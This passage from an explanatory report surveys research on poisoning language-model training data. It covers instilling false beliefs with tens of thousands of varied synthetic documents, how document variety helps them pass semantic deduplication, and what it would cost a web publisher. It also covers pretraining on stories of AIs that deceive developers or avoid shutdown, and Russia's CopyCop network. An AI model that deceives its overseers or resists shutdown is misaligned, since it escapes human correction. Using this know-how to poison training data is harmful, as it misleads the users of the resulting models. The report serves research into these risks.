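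For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The team mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly to stop the trained model from bringing up the claim in unrelated answers. The claims ranged from plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group) to technical (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

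The models repeated the claims and also applied them in other tasks. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used 450°F in code it wrote for a smart oven. Most of the beliefs persisted after the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, and through a four-turn debate in which a second model pointed out contradictions. Letting a reasoning model think for up to 1,200 tokens made no consistent difference.

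Beliefs that came only from a persuasive prompt also influenced answers, but they usually didn't last under such pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same weakness in a hybrid method, which trains a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact to believe whatever facts its prompt contains. The model's beliefs didn't survive sustained argument. The comparison models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact, resisted better.

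Training worked least well on the absurd claims. The model trained on the gravity claim applied it to physics problems, but identified the error when asked to find fault with a text that contained it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the model gave to the false version before this training predicted success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. The same number of documents therefore has much more effect when the model already gives the claim a fair probability.

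Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to see how many it takes to instill a belief. It typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. Belief in the plausible and technical claims was well established by 10,000, while belief in the absurd ones kept increasing up to 40,000.

### What the variety adds

In another test, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how varied they were, from paraphrases of a single description of the claim to texts of different kinds written from many separate prompts. Variety made little difference when the models were asked about the claim directly, but a large difference when the questions were indirect, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact numbers.

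This agrees with the Pennsylvania team's pretraining experiments, in which explanations in new forms taught implied facts much better than paraphrases did. A model trained on 40,000 rewordings can answer the question they all address, but training on the wider collection also changes how it handles related subjects. Slocum and colleagues argue that varied documents make the model fit the claim into what it already knows. This is plausible, though their tests measure the model's answers and don't show the mechanism.

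Another experiment in the study held the amount of training constant and replaced new documents with repeats. For example, a model might read 2,000 documents 20 times each instead of 40,000 once. This worked about as well for the plausible and technical claims, but for one absurd claim, the share of answers agreeing with it fell from 80 to 50 percent. So once a collection has a couple of thousand different texts, repeating them can replace writing more, unless the claim is hard to believe. The study didn't test one text repeated 40,000 times, so it doesn't measure the effect of publishing only copies of a single text.

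Agreement between the documents mattered a good deal. Texts that contradicted the background story or referred to the claim only vaguely taught it less well, while making the documents look more realistic helped little. This refines Waight and colleagues' suggestion that the Chinese government gains influence by phrasing its ideas consistently, because in Slocum's experiments the content had to be consistent but the forms varied widely.

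The models believed the claim about equally whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Models trained this way don't seem to discount a claim for lacking a reputable source. With web data, some of that discounting happens before training, when blocklists and quality filters remove documents.

Generating many different texts by machine is also cheap. The 40,000 documents for one claim cost about $80, so cost is mostly no longer a reason to copy one text instead.

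### Documents about how AIs behave

Slocum and colleagues taught one claim at a time to a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to make a broader change during pretraining, to how a model expects an AI to behave. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. Each of the 4,174 test questions described a situation and offered an AI two courses of action. One was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users would want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

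For 2,671 of the questions, the team had language models write documents about AIs in similar situations. Each question got about 2,800 documents in which the AI acts well and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents took the form of research papers, lecture transcripts, film plots and science fiction, among others. One model's training data included the 7.5 million documents about good behaviour, and another model's included the 7.4 million about bad behaviour. In each case, they made up about 1 percent of the tokens. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, so that it could test whether any effect would spread to them.

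| What the model trained on | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs cut misaligned choices by 36 points, and the effect carried over to questions the documents didn't cover. Documents about misaligned AIs raised misaligned choices by 6 points and had no effect on questions they didn't cover. The web already contains a lot of writing about dangerous AI and less about AIs that behave well, which may be why adding 1 percent more about dangerous AI changed little. If that is right, the effect of a collection depends on both its size and what the corpus already contains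 on its subject.

Much of the effect survived chat training. All the models had the same chat training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given documents about well-behaved AIs in base training then chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model given documents about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one, so the harm didn't last in that case, but a different training schedule did produce lasting harm. Adding the documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 10 percent of base training gave most of the benefit. Hubble's small models likewise memorized text best when it came at the end of training.

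The questions offer two choices and closely resemble the documents, so the 9 percent doesn't predict how often a deployed system would misbehave. The main comparisons also change what the documents say but not how varied they are. A collection of near-copies of the same size might have done as well or much worse.

Companies may come to use this kind of training deliberately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents had discussed.

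### How many pages it would take on the web

The experiments differ enormously in how densely the documents filled the training data. The table includes the Chinese government scripts for comparison.

| Experiment | Different documents | How densely they appeared | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | One per billion tokens, for the largest model | Gibberish after a trigger |
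| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 for most claims | Half of the documents | Belief in a false claim |
| Scripted Chinese news and Llama 2 | 6,400 | All of the added pretraining text | More favourable answers about China's government |
| Tice and colleagues | 7.5 million, about 2,800 per situation | 1 in 100 tokens, or one per 195 million tokens for each situation | Choices about how an AI acts |

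Only the first and last rows resemble web pretraining, and neither concerns an ordinary factual claim. If it still took 10,000 documents to instill a belief when they were spread through a web corpus, a publisher would have to get many more than that crawled. The Olmo 3 team's quality and language filters kept about 15 percent of documents, and its final mix used about a third of what was left after deduplication. A page that matches no other would have about a 1 in 20 chance of reaching training, compared with 1 in 80 for all crawled documents. At 1 in 20, the publisher would need about 200,000 crawled pages making the same claim to get 10,000 into training.

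The real figure could be much higher or lower. Research on forgetting suggests that a model may learn less from text spread thinly through pretraining than from the same text concentrated in fine-tuning. But a model has less to unlearn when the claim concerns a village or company that hardly anyone writes about.

### Removing texts by meaning

MinHash can't reduce a collection of different documents with one message, because the documents share too little wording. Semantic deduplication might, since it compares what documents are about. The usual procedure is SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2023. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using SemDeDup on the training clips for a set of video models.

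They computed an embedding for each clip. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so they used k-means, an algorithm that groups items around central points, to sort the embeddings into 10,000 clusters. They compared pairs only within a cluster, which cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of about 10,000 if the clusters are equal in size. From each set of duplicates they kept the clip with the highest resolution. This removed about 30 percent of the clips.

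The measure of closeness is usually the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. To compute it, a program multiplies the embeddings number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two lengths:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The two journalists from the MinHash example wrote separately about one event, and their reports had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05. Suppose the event was the reopening of a bridge, and embeddings had only three numbers instead of hundreds or thousands. The first report's embedding is (6, 3, 2) and the second's is (6, 2, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 36 + 6 + 6 = 48. Each embedding has length 7, the square root of 36 + 9 + 4, so the cosine similarity is 48/(7 × 7), or about 0.98. A page about the bridge's toll charges, with the embedding (2, 3, 6), has a similarity of 33/49, or about 0.67, to the first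 report.

Li and colleagues, who built CuraWeb, give 0.95 as a typical cutoff in text pipelines. With that cutoff, a program would delete one of the two reports, although neither journalist had seen the other's work. It would also delete one of two machine-written versions of the same invented story, because an embedding represents what a text is about but not how it was produced.

Removing genuine reports can also shift the balance between competing claims. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, when training texts conflict, models tend to favor the claim that appears more often. If ten reporters independently describe an event and one site publishes a false version, true reports outnumber false ones ten to one. If semantic deduplication then reduces the ten reports to one but keeps the false version because its different story gives it a different embedding, each account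 appears once. Nobody has measured how often this happens in a real corpus.

This helps to explain why the method is uncommon in web pretraining. The CuraWeb team does use it and found that it works well on template pages, with up to 99.96 percent of the documents in some clusters being redundant. The method is less reliable near the cutoff, so for pairs that score between 0.90 and 1.00 the team replaced the fixed cutoff with its voting scheme, which kept a large number of technical documents from being removed.

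It is unclear whether the method would remove Slocum's 40,000 documents. A textbook passage and a news story about the same cake recipe may differ enough to escape a cutoff of 0.95, while 40,000 paraphrases of one description probably would not. If so, the variety that makes a model generalise a claim would also help the documents pass this filter.

### CopyCop's rewritten news

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news sites that uses language models to rewrite other outlets' articles, a method between reposting articles and writing new ones. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future has tracked it since 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, the network published more than 19,000 articles a month in 2024. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with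 New Websites and Targets* (2025) reports more than 300 new sites in 2025, mostly posing as local media in the United States, France and Germany. The company considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan operates them with support from Russian military intelligence.

Some of the rewritten articles still contain text from the model or its instructions. One article on a fake Texas site opens with a model's explanation that it will work within its knowledge cutoff of January 2023. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 of the network's French articles from 84 sites and found leaked instructions to the model on 50 of those sites, including a complete ten-point list of editorial rules. They also found a lot of redundancy between articles, despite the machine rewriting. Much of it may come from running every article through the same rules.

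Recorded Future and Icard's team both trace CopyCop's text to Meta's Llama 3 family, though Icard's team also sees signs of Mistral models. Recorded Future thinks the most likely candidates are two modified versions with 8 billion parameters. When Shilov and colleagues tested paraphrases by an unmodified Llama 3 of that size, each contributed about as much to memorization as 0.13 exact copies. If CopyCop's rewriting is as thorough, MinHash would seldom match an article to its source, and training on both would add little to a model's memorization of the source's wording.

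From March 2025 the network also set up mirrors of its French sites on subdomains of other sites it owned. Deduplication would treat these like any other mirrors.

Most of the campaign's 19,000 articles a month carry no invented story, so the count makes the campaign look larger than it is. Of 35 American sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, only six had published or circulated the network's own fabrications. The other 29 republished rewritten news, apparently to make the outlets look real. Each fabricated story appeared on only a handful of sites. One, which accused President Zelensky of paying journalists to criticise Donald Trump, ran on one CopyCop site and then on two more. At the 2024 rate, the network would publish about 228,000 articles a year across all its subjects, close to the 200,000 crawled pages that a single claim might need under the assumptions above. Far more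 of the articles share a general slant against Ukraine than repeat any one story, so if the text did reach a model, it would be more likely to shift the model's tone, as in the Llama 2 experiment, than to teach it a particular fabrication.

Recorded Future writes that poisoning language models has become a stated aim of Russian influence actors, and cites remarks that Dougan made in Moscow in January 2025. In the passages it quotes, Dougan complained that Western models were poor at amplifying Russian news and said that models needed training from a Russian perspective, which is not the same as poisoning them. He had asked the state agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models himself.

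There is no published evidence that CopyCop's text has reached a training corpus. DFRLab's search of Common Crawl covered Pravda, RT, Doppelgänger and Glassbridge, but not CopyCop. The network's sites are also unlikely to be crawled heavily, since operators register them in batches and many then sit dormant or post only filler. Recorded Future (2024) found in June that the new AI-generated articles had barely spread on social media, so crawlers probably had few links to follow to them.

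In an audit for NewsGuard, Sadeghi (2024) nevertheless found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives from Dougan's network of fake local news sites 32 percent of the time and cited the sites as sources. The chatbots probably found the sites they cited through live search, as in NewsGuard's later test of Pravda, and the audit gives no evidence that any model learned the stories in training.
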